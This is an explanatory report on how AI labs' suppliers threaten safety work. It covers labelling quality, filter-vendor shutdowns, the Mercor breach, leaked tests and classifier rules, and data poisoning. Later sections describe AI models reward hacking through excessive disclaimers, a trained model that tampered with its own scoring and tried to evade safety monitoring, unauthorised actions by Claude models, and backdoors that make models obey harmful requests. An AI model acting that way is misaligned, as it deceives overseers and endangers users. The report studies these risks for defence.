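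Anthropic's method avoids part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to flag a fixed share of real conversations, so a change of labellers couldn't have changed how many it flagged. The labels, or the machine-written examples Anthropic uses instead, still determine which conversations score highest.

### Measuring the shift with an overlap set

A lab can measure label shift by having both suppliers label the same set of messages, called an overlap set. Suppose both teams label all 10,000 messages in the example and make their mistakes independently. Both teams flag 147 messages, only the old team flags 131, only the new team flags 307, and neither flags the other 9,415. They agree on 95.6% of the messages, but they would agree on 92.9% by chance, so kappa is only 0.38.

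McNemar's test, which Young uses to compare guard models, shows whether one team really flags more than the other. It ignores the messages on which the teams agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

(307 − 131)² / (307 + 131) ≈ 71

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the new team is clearly quicker to flag. But with an overlap set of 500 messages, the lab would expect about 22 disagreements and a value of about 3.5. The lab could easily conclude that nothing had changed, even though the new team was missing twice as many violations.

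Ordinary traffic contains few violations, so a lab will want to add more to the overlap set. This makes the test more informative but also changes kappa. If half the messages broke the policy, the same two teams, with the same error rates, would get a kappa of 0.70. A lab should therefore ask any supplier that advertises "substantial agreement" what share of the test messages broke the policy.

Neither kappa nor McNemar's test shows which team is right. To find out, whoever wrote the policy has to read the 438 messages on which the teams disagree. They would find that 36 of the 131 messages flagged only by the old team were violations, as were 16 of the 307 flagged only by the new team. The reading takes perhaps a few days and shows the lab which parts of the policy the new team has misunderstood, but it won't reveal the four violations that both teams missed.

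The best time to build an overlap set, a group of messages labelled by both suppliers, is while both are still working, so the lab can ask each to explain its choices. OpenAI would have had to hurry, since Sama delivered its last batch within weeks of cancelling. But a lab that has kept its old messages and labels can still build the set after the old supplier has gone, by paying the new one to relabel some of those messages.

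### Perspective API and the trouble with renting

Perspective API is a free online service that scores how toxic a piece of text is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. AI developers relied on it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

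Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for its safety classifier. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Users have had about ten months to prepare, which is generous compared with the notice some labelling firms have given.

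Perspective's users had a less obvious problem long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions or announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective scored 21,744 of the openings as toxic when the collection was published in 2020, but only 11,676 when Pozzobon and colleagues resubmitted the same text in February 2023. A company that blocked everything above the standard cut-off of 0.5 would therefore have blocked 46% fewer of these openings.

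The changes also disrupted published comparisons. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective classified their output as toxic. It scored the models at different times, and so with different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the old outputs together, 24 models changed places, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months. The newer scores may well have been better, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to correct its biases. But comparisons between old and new scores partly measured Jigsaw's updates.

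Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Anyone who rents a safety filter could use the same method. A company could send the same thousand messages every week, and if the scores changed, it would know the seller had changed something. In effect, it would be building an overlap set from one supplier at two dates.

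After the closure, nobody will be able to score text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a replacement with the original. That comparison won't cover the messages of a company's own users. To include them, a company will need to run a sample through Perspective before the end of December and keep the scores.

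A similar product may not behave similarly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API on the same Reddit posts. On those from 2022, Perspective had an F1 of 0.44 for hateful posts and the Moderation API had 0.06. A company that had switched from Perspective to the Moderation API without adjusting anything would have lost nearly all its ability to catch hate speech in this material. It would also have depended on an outside supplier again. Hartmann and colleagues point out that customers access OpenAI's service through a model name ending in "latest", and that OpenAI may change the model behind that name. A downloaded guard model at least stays the same until its user replaces it.

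### When a bigger company buys the filter

On 16 September 2025, Lakera and Pangea, which made filters that protect AI applications from malicious prompts, announced that they were being sold to competing security companies. Check Point was buying Lakera, and CrowdStrike was buying Pangea (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lakera's and Pangea's customers were mostly businesses that use AI models, so the sales affected companies building on AI labs' products more than the labs themselves.

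Lakera's filter seems to have survived so far. Check Point promised its customers that they could benefit from it immediately, and ChannelE2E reported that Check Point was building it into Infinity, its wider security platform. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard* describes how developers can sign up for the filter on its own, with 10,000 free requests a month. CrowdStrike (2025) likewise said it would use Pangea to extend its Falcon platform. There's no public evidence that either filter got worse. The risk for existing customers is probably gradual, since a buyer that wants the filter for its own platform has less reason to support people who use it separately.

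In September 2026 Harvey, a legal technology company, bought Guardrails AI, which created open-source tools that check whether AI agents are behaving as intended. The founders and their team will join Harvey's product and engineering organisation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey. If Harvey puts the team to work on legal software, a hospital or bank that uses the open-source code will have to find somebody else to update the checks as agents and attacks change.

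## Leaks through suppliers

After a leak, a lab still has its labels, tests and guidelines, but someone else has them too. The biggest known leak from an AI data supplier began in March 2026 with a malicious update to a free piece of software.

### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, has 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web. Its developers used Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, to keep their own code safe. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login.

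On 24 March the hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. (The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, but LiteLLM's date is more likely to be right.) The added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Companies whose systems fetched the latest version in that window probably lost their keys, while those that had set their systems to use a particular older version were safe.

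About a week later, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" caught in the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. If that's right, about three-quarters of the data concerned Mercor's workers. But size is a poor guide to importance here, since a labelling guideline that took a lab a year to write would fit in a megabyte.

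The labs worried most that their training methods had leaked, but this is also the least certain part of what was reported. WIRED reported that the hackers might have learned how several labs choose, label and use their data. Nolan described similar reports as unconfirmed. Mercor has since acknowledged only a "very limited" effect on customer information.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic's response is less clear, because The Next Web's summary mentions an investigation, but the article itself says only that Anthropic had made no public comment.

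Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions that month, which accused the company of failing to train its staff in good security practice. The Wall Street Journal, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counted at least seven and said the leaked material allegedly included facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some plaintiffs also objected to how Mercor monitored them and used their interview recordings, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor denies the allegations.

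On 25 June Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said the hack had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. An early lawsuit mentioned 40,000 people, which is about 0.8% of five million, so the two claims could both be true. Mercor began notifying the affected experts that day, three months after the attack.

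Mercor also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. This is hard to reconcile with reports about Meta. 茄子, citing WIRED, wrote in July that Meta had still not resumed work. Teiss reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review, but doesn't say where Meta announced this. Perhaps Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

The breach doesn't seem to have done Mercor much commercial damage. The company took in more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company wants to open an office in Asia and win Chinese AI developers as customers. American labs that were nervous about rivals learning their methods may also be nervous about sharing a supplier with Chinese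 developers.

### Who stopped the work

The hackers copied Mercor's data but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't stop the company from operating. Meta's projects stopped because Meta paused them, apparently for at least fifteen weeks, although the poisoned software was online for 40 minutes.

Meta could probably wait because it owned 49% of Scale AI, which sells much the same services. OpenAI had dropped Scale the year before and was relying more on newer suppliers, including Mercor. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much this influenced their decisions, but a lab with a good alternative supplier will find it easier to be strict about security.

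There's no public evidence that the pause weakened a safeguard. Nobody has even said whether Meta's projects at Mercor included safety work.

### Borrowed logins, a stolen key and open documents

Claude Mythos Preview was an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities. In testing, it completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack. In April 2026, Anthropic released it only to a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) collects press reports that members of a private Discord group got into the model the same day, partly by using the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group members showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

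Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity extended beyond that environment. A lab can end such a leak quickly by cancelling the logins, but it can't take back the model outputs people already have.

Evaluators are also attractive targets because of the access they hold. METR sometimes has keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. Someone who stole a key to a model without safeguards wouldn't need a jailbreak. METR (2026) described two near-misses from that spring.

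In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app written mostly by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password a program uses to access a model. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

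METR was slow to notice because its normal work also involves huge numbers of queries and many strange errors. The key also had no spending limit. But it gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage.

In May METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get at frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to phish METR's staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a route from its public website into a database of unpublished evaluation results, some of which came from private models and shouldn't have been there. The hackers tried that route in passing but apparently never found the bug they needed to get in. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

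Once METR knew about the hackers, it turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what had happened. This interruption, too, came from a precaution, but METR still put the faulty service back online a few days later without noticing the bug.

Scale AI exposed its customers' material without being hacked, by leaving Google Docs open to anyone with the link. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that it could read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents, which covered Scale's work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Some were manuals that Google had marked confidential. Other files listed contractors' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped staff from sharing documents publicly. Nobody has shown that a rival used the files, but it's difficult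 to know who read them.

### What a leak does to a test

Some safety material only works while other people haven't seen it. By contrast, if a rival steals the data a lab used to train its model on tax, the lab loses a commercial advantage, but the model is still just as good at tax.

Test questions are the clearest example. If someone posts them online with their answers, a lab's software can collect the page and the next model can train on it. A careless supplier might also reuse the questions in a practice task that it sells to another lab. Researchers call this contamination. The model can then score well by remembering the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new question.

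A model that has memorised a test can look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. Memorised answers to a test of dangerous biology will make it look more dangerous, and the lab may delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily. Memorised answers to a test of whether it refuses harmful requests will make it look safer. The second error is worse, and a lab is also less likely to look for it, because good safety scores don't delay a launch.

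A lab can detect contamination by keeping some questions to itself. Suppose it gives a supplier 200 questions and holds back another 200 of the same difficulty. A model that can answer 60% of them without having memorised any should score about 60% on both sets. If it has also memorised a quarter of the supplier's questions, it will score about 70% on that set. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more only about 4% of the time. With 50 questions in each set, chance would produce one about 30% of the time, so the gap would be weak evidence of contamination.

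To replace a leaked test, experts have to write new questions and check the answers. The lab then has to run its older models on the new test to tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the questions. An outside evaluator that no longer has access to a retired model can't run it on the new test, so it permanently loses that comparison.

### Leaked rules and exposed workers

Much of what a safety classifier blocks is easy to guess, such as requests for help with nerve agents. Leaked rulings on borderline cases and labelled examples are more useful to an attacker, who could train a rough copy of the classifier on them and practise against it. In Anthropic's tests of its older classifier design, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability for roughly every 53,000 queries. An attacker who sent Claude that many questions about chemical weapons would probably lose the account fairly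 early, but nobody would notice the same questions being sent to a private copy. An attack that beats the copy won't always beat the original, but it gives the attacker a much better starting point.

The lab may see signs of such a leak in its traffic, like a growing number of messages that score just below the threshold, or users who repeat odd phrases from the guidelines. It can make a leak easier to detect by putting an invented term in the supplier's copy and searching for it online and in users' messages.

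After a leak, the lab could keep most of the policy, since nerve agents are as dangerous as before. It would have to collect examples of the new evasions, label them and retrain the classifier. Meanwhile, it could lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms. Attackers with the rulebook would probably get through more often than Piet and colleagues found, since they assumed attackers knew nothing about the detector.

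If a leak reveals which chemist labels a lab's weapons examples, somebody could offer that chemist money for the guidelines or threaten the chemist's family. No public report suggests that this has happened to Mercor's contractors, but it would be hard to detect because victims have good reasons to keep quiet. A sudden change in one person's labels might be a sign of it. The supplier could also offer workers a confidential contact and promise that they won't lose pay for reporting a threat.

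Mercor offered its experts identity protection, which helps against bank fraud but does little against blackmail. Exposed workers also can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Moving them to less sensitive projects would protect them and the lab, but if only a few dozen specialists know the subject, the lab could lose much of its workforce and have to find, vet and train replacements.

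### Pausing the only supplier

Pausing work with a supplier after a leak protects only the data the lab would otherwise have sent, and only if the intruder still has access or the supplier is still careless. In the first few days nobody knows whether either is true, so a pause seems sensible even for a lab with no second supplier. It also gives the supplier a strong reason to investigate properly.

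After that, whether to extend the pause depends on the work. Mercor needed three months to finish its investigation. A classifier for a slow-changing subject could probably get through a pause that long by labelling its own updates. But leaked rules make new kinds of attack more likely, and self-labelling handles those badly, so a long pause after such a leak could do more harm than continuing.

When the evaluator is running a pre-release test, the lab can also postpone the release. If it pauses the test but launches on schedule, it protects its secrets by skipping a safety check, which leaves everyone else worse off.

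A lab can usually pause some of a contractor's work without stopping all of it. It could stop sending new secrets but let workers finish labelling material that has already leaked, since there's little left to protect. It could also say what would make it resume, such as new credentials and a report from outside investigators. Without such conditions, a pause can easily become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. OpenAI's decision to keep working with Mercor while it investigated looks defensible, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it restricted what Mercor could see.

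Harsh pauses also discourage suppliers from disclosing leaks. A supplier that expects to lose its biggest customer if it admits a leak will be tempted to say nothing until hackers publish the data. Contracts can require suppliers to report incidents, but suppliers will still be more open with customers who react proportionately.

### Giving suppliers less to leak

A lab can limit the damage from a leak by giving each supplier only part of its material. Suppose it has 1,000 test questions, and each supplier has a 10% chance of leaking everything it holds in a given year. If one supplier has all the questions, the lab has a 10% chance of losing the whole test. If four suppliers have 250 each and leak independently, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one leak rises to 34%, and the lab still loses an average of 100 questions a year, but it nearly always has a working test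 left.

Suppliers don't always fail independently. If all four run the same software, and there's a 2% chance each year of an attack like the one on LiteLLM exposing all of them, the chance of losing the whole test is at least 2%. That's still much lower than 10%, but at least 200 times the 0.01% calculated earlier. The lab should ask suppliers what software they share and whether they use only versions they have checked.

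Labelling guidelines are harder to split up, because people can't apply rules they haven't read. A lab could still divide the work by subject, so that the team labelling biology never sees the rules for explosives. It could also withhold the classifier's threshold and known weaknesses, which labellers don't need.

Marked test items help trace a leak. A lab can put a long random string, called a canary, in every file, as BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, does. Developers can then remove any page containing the string from their training data, and anyone can check whether a model can complete it. Neither works if whoever copies the questions leaves the string out. A lab can also give each supplier slightly different wording. Two versions of each of five questions give enough combinations to tell 32 suppliers apart, if all five questions turn up.

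The strongest protection is probably to have contractors work inside the lab's own systems, so that the supplier never stores the material. Mercor said this was why the breach had so little effect on its customers. The lab still has to control internal access. Meta, for example, paused an internal training project because employees' data had become visible to colleagues (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026).

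A lab that has contractors work on its own systems also has to control what the supplier records. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that the stolen data included screenshots of contractors' computers. If a supplier's monitoring software takes a screenshot every few minutes, the lab's confidential questions and rules will end up on the supplier's servers anyway. To prevent this, the lab should ban such screenshots and track the workers' hours itself.

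## Careless, faked and tampered work in labels and feedback

A supplier can stay in business, leak nothing and still deliver bad labels. Some workers rush, some use a chatbot to do the job, and a few deliberately do it badly.

### Why rushing pays

Many labelling jobs pay a piece rate, a fixed sum for each finished task. Suppose a worker gets 50 cents for comparing two answers. Reading both carefully takes two minutes, so a careful worker earns $15 an hour. Someone who skims for 30 seconds earns $60 an hour. Even if the supplier refuses to pay for half of the skimmer's work, the skimmer still earns twice as much as the careful worker.

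Short deadlines also push honest people toward careless work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid anything for such time, which gives people a good reason to hurry when tasks appear. The union campaigns for these workers, so the percentages may be too high, and the survey didn't check anyone's labels.

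Subcontracting makes this worse. A lab may hire a supplier that recruits through a second company, which in turn uses freelancers. Each firm keeps part of the fee, so less reaches the person who reads the text. Sama's labellers, for example, took home less than a sixth of what OpenAI paid for their time. If a freelancer has a question about an unclear rule, both the question and the answer have to pass through every firm in between, and someone on a piece rate earns nothing while waiting. A firm in the middle that finds a bad batch can redo it at its own expense and admit the problem to its customer, or deliver it and hope the customer doesn't notice.

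Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the lab pays for effort it can't see. Feedback data are especially prone to it. If someone labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the mistake is obvious, but people can honestly disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that this makes it hard to tell whether a worker is trying.

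### Spam on Scale's work for Google

Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts, in which specialists in relevant fields were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained and Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents describe the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

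A former manager who reviewed the work told Inc. that customers asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked whether the workers had them. The manager also said that Scale once added 800 spammers to the team. Many spammers still got paid, and some of those Scale caught disguised their location and came back. Staff received memos with instructions to reject or remove workers from whole countries, including Kenya and Egypt, which must have excluded many honest workers too.

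Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. The documents mostly concern what workers submitted, so the claim about safeguards could be largely true. Google still planned to spend more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that it either found the finished data good enough or had no better supplier.

### Labellers who use chatbots

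In 2023, researchers estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to write their answers. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and adds a survey that ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 surveyed researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot text in their data. The share whose data contained such text is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years of experience noticed it more often (60%) than newer ones did. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

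Labs have the same problem, although those figures come mostly from academic studies and labs may supervise their contractors more closely. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another shared what looked like a termination letter, in which the employer said it had found problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

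Faked work is hard to detect. In 2023 and 2024, Scale advised its supervisors to run suspicious work through an AI detector called ZeroGPT. By 2026, a document told reviewers on the OpenAI projects not to use any AI detector, because such tools aren't reliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, odd punctuation and people who finish very quickly. These signs help when workers write text, but a worker who only picks answer A or B leaves no prose to inspect, and can wait a minute before clicking to avoid finishing too fast.

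When contractors secretly use a chatbot, the lab pays human rates for feedback from a model that may be older and worse than its own. Unlike a lab that deliberately uses AI feedback, it hasn't chosen the model and doesn't know which labels came from it. If many contractors use the same chatbot, they also make the same mistakes, which are much harder to detect than mistakes that differ from person to person.

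Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes sabotaged the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

### How a wrong preference reaches the model

Liu and colleagues add the worker's effort, θ, to the standard formula that predicts a worker's choice from the answers' scores, r(A) and r(B):

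P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A is two points better. A careful worker (θ = 1) picks it 88% of the time, a half-hearted one (θ = 0.5) 73%, and someone who clicks at random (θ = 0) 50%. The lab doesn't know θ and normally trains the reward model as if it were 1. If everyone works at half effort, the reward model learns that A is one point better instead of two. It still ranks the answers correctly, so a lab with enough comparisons can train a useful reward model even if its workers are rather lazy.

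Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If hurried workers favour any answer that opens with a safety warning, without checking whether it goes on to give dangerous instructions, the reward model might learn to add two points for the warning and subtract only one for the instructions. An answer with both would then score one point more than a plain refusal with neither.

During reinforcement learning, the main model will eventually produce a warning followed by the instructions, and the high score will make such answers more common. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy preferences throughout public datasets and warns that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors.

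Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested a simple version of this by swapping some of the labels used to train reward models. These models picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored their picks. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a lab that watched only those scores would have missed the problem.

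### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Wu also measured how many wrong labels it takes to degrade a reward model. In a small model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), randomly swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. In a model with two billion parameters, it took about 33% to halve the gap. The lone saboteur's doubts therefore seem reasonable, since one person among 200 who always picks the worst answer would spoil only about 0.5% of the labels.

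Other recent results suggest that reward models cope fairly well with random mistakes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same scaling trend appeared even after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though it probably takes more comparisons to see the trend clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the labels with random ones, and the reward model's accuracy on the public RewardBench test fell from 84% to 76%. A random label is right about half the time, so this is milder than reversing half of the labels. Accuracy on the safety questions held up comparatively well, probably because the better answer is usually clear.

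Real labeling mistakes are more common when the choice is close. Wu compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest winners did little harm to the reward model, while swapping them on the closest calls nearly destroyed its ability to tell good answers from bad. So a lab shouldn't assume it can safely tolerate one wrong label in six, especially for a safety policy whose hard cases are mostly close calls.

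A lab could easily miss the damage. With 10% of the labels swapped, Wu's reward models ranked pairs correctly only 0.9 percentage points less often, a drop few people would investigate. Statistical tests detected the corruption, but they needed either several trained models or a reference known to be clean. This is a good reason for a lab to keep a small set of carefully checked labels. *CleanRM* (2026) also uses a few clean labels to correct the training itself.

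Software can corrupt labels too, and the workers may not notice. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases the page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice, and they didn't object in 91% of them. Some wrote confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People discovered it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

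### Broken practice tasks

In RL environments, the automatically scored practice tasks, a wrong answer key is one equivalent of a bad label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong answers. Accuracy on maths tests was measurably lower with 20% to 30% of the answers wrong, and newer training algorithms didn't make up for bad data. Reward models probably tolerate more errors because they learn from many similar comparisons, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the model attempts the task.

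A task the model can cheat on may do more harm than one with a wrong answer. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model had learned to add too many disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

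By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored them only after they were fixed. The post does not say which environments Anthropic had bought and which it had made itself, so the figure doesn't measure suppliers' quality, but it does show that a leading lab was using many flawed environments.

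Automated monitors correctly flagged some bad environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A lab that buys environments has the same problem and must also get another company to fix them.

To find out what such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model took harmful actions to get a high score, including attacking computer systems, tampering with its own scoring and trying to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models, and the same model before this training, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training would, so it doesn't show what happens when 10% of environments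 are flawed. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to incidents in 2026 in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, but it hasn't established this.

### Gold items and second opinions

Gold items, tasks with known answers, are the cheapest way to catch careless people. Liu and colleagues argue that these items should have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. In their test with 90 workers on Prolific, some got realistic gold items and others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The realistic items better separated workers who were accurate on the rest of the job from those who weren't.

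But workers adapt to checks. If a bonus depends on passing, a sensible worker puts in just enough effort to pass, so extra gold items are less useful than one would expect. If workers' effort never changed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grew. Liu and colleagues prove that when workers adapt, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 gold items to 400 would reduce it by only a little more than half.

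Gold items also need clear answers, but the most damaging mistakes in Wu's experiment were on close calls. A worker can therefore pass every gold item and still be careless on close calls. A worker who secretly uses a chatbot will probably pass too, since chatbots are good at easy questions.

Duplicate labelling works better for close calls. Several people label the same item, and the lab takes the majority view or sends disagreements to an expert. If each of three workers is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, at three times the price. But if a third of the workers paste everything into the same chatbot, at least two of the three will be using it on about a quarter of the items, and its answer will be the majority view, which is another common-cause failure.

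### How many labels to check

In an audit, an expert rereads a random sample of finished labels. If a share p of the labels is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad label is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the labels in a batch are bad, checking 59 at random will find at least one bad label with 95% probability. At two minutes a check, this takes about two hours, so a lab has little reason to skip it. If all 59 are fine, the lab can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the batch is bad, but a batch of a million could still contain tens of thousands of bad labels.

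Spot checks by an expert work for carelessness, which tends to affect many labels, but not for rare, deliberate tampering. If someone tampers with 250 labels in a million, 59 checks have only about a 1.5% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the expert needs about 12,000 checks, which would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. This assumes the expert recognises every tampered label on sight, and the number of checks doubles if the expert recognises only half.

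Spreading the checks evenly over the workers doesn't help. Suppose 500 people labelled 2,000 items each, and one of them did all the tampering. If 12.5% of that person's labels are bad, checking 23 of them would probably expose the tampering. But the lab doesn't know whom to check, so it would have to check 23 labels from each of the 500 people, or 11,500 in total. The lab saves time only if something else narrows the search, such as odd login times or a tip-off from a colleague. If there are ten suspects, it needs 230 checks.

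### When a few hundred examples are enough

Research on data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour, suggests that as few as 250 bad items can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, in models of every size they tested, though 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

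The backdoor in those experiments only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The poisoned documents were also of a kind that labs collect from the web and labelling firms don't normally supply.

A second set of experiments is closer to a supplier's work. Souly and colleagues poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even with a hundred times as much clean data. They note that labs often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there's less research on how practical that would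 be. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the earliest stage of training would survive a lab's full safety training, but in one experiment further training on clean data weakened it.

Results on feedback data are mixed. *GREAT* (2025) sums up earlier studies in which tampering with 1% to 5% of preference data could steer a model. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), tampering with 10% had only a limited effect on the models' answers, because the models learned the attacker's preference but it carried over only partly to what they wrote. If an attacker needs to alter 1% of a million comparisons, that's 10,000, which would take one person 143 shifts at the pace of Sama's labellers (70 passages a shift). A hacker who could alter the supplier's files would therefore be a bigger worry than a single bad worker. But 1% may not be a safe limit, because the number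 of bad examples may matter more than the percentage here too.

There is no public case of a labelling firm or its workers planting a backdoor in a lab's model, though a skilled attempt would leave little evidence.

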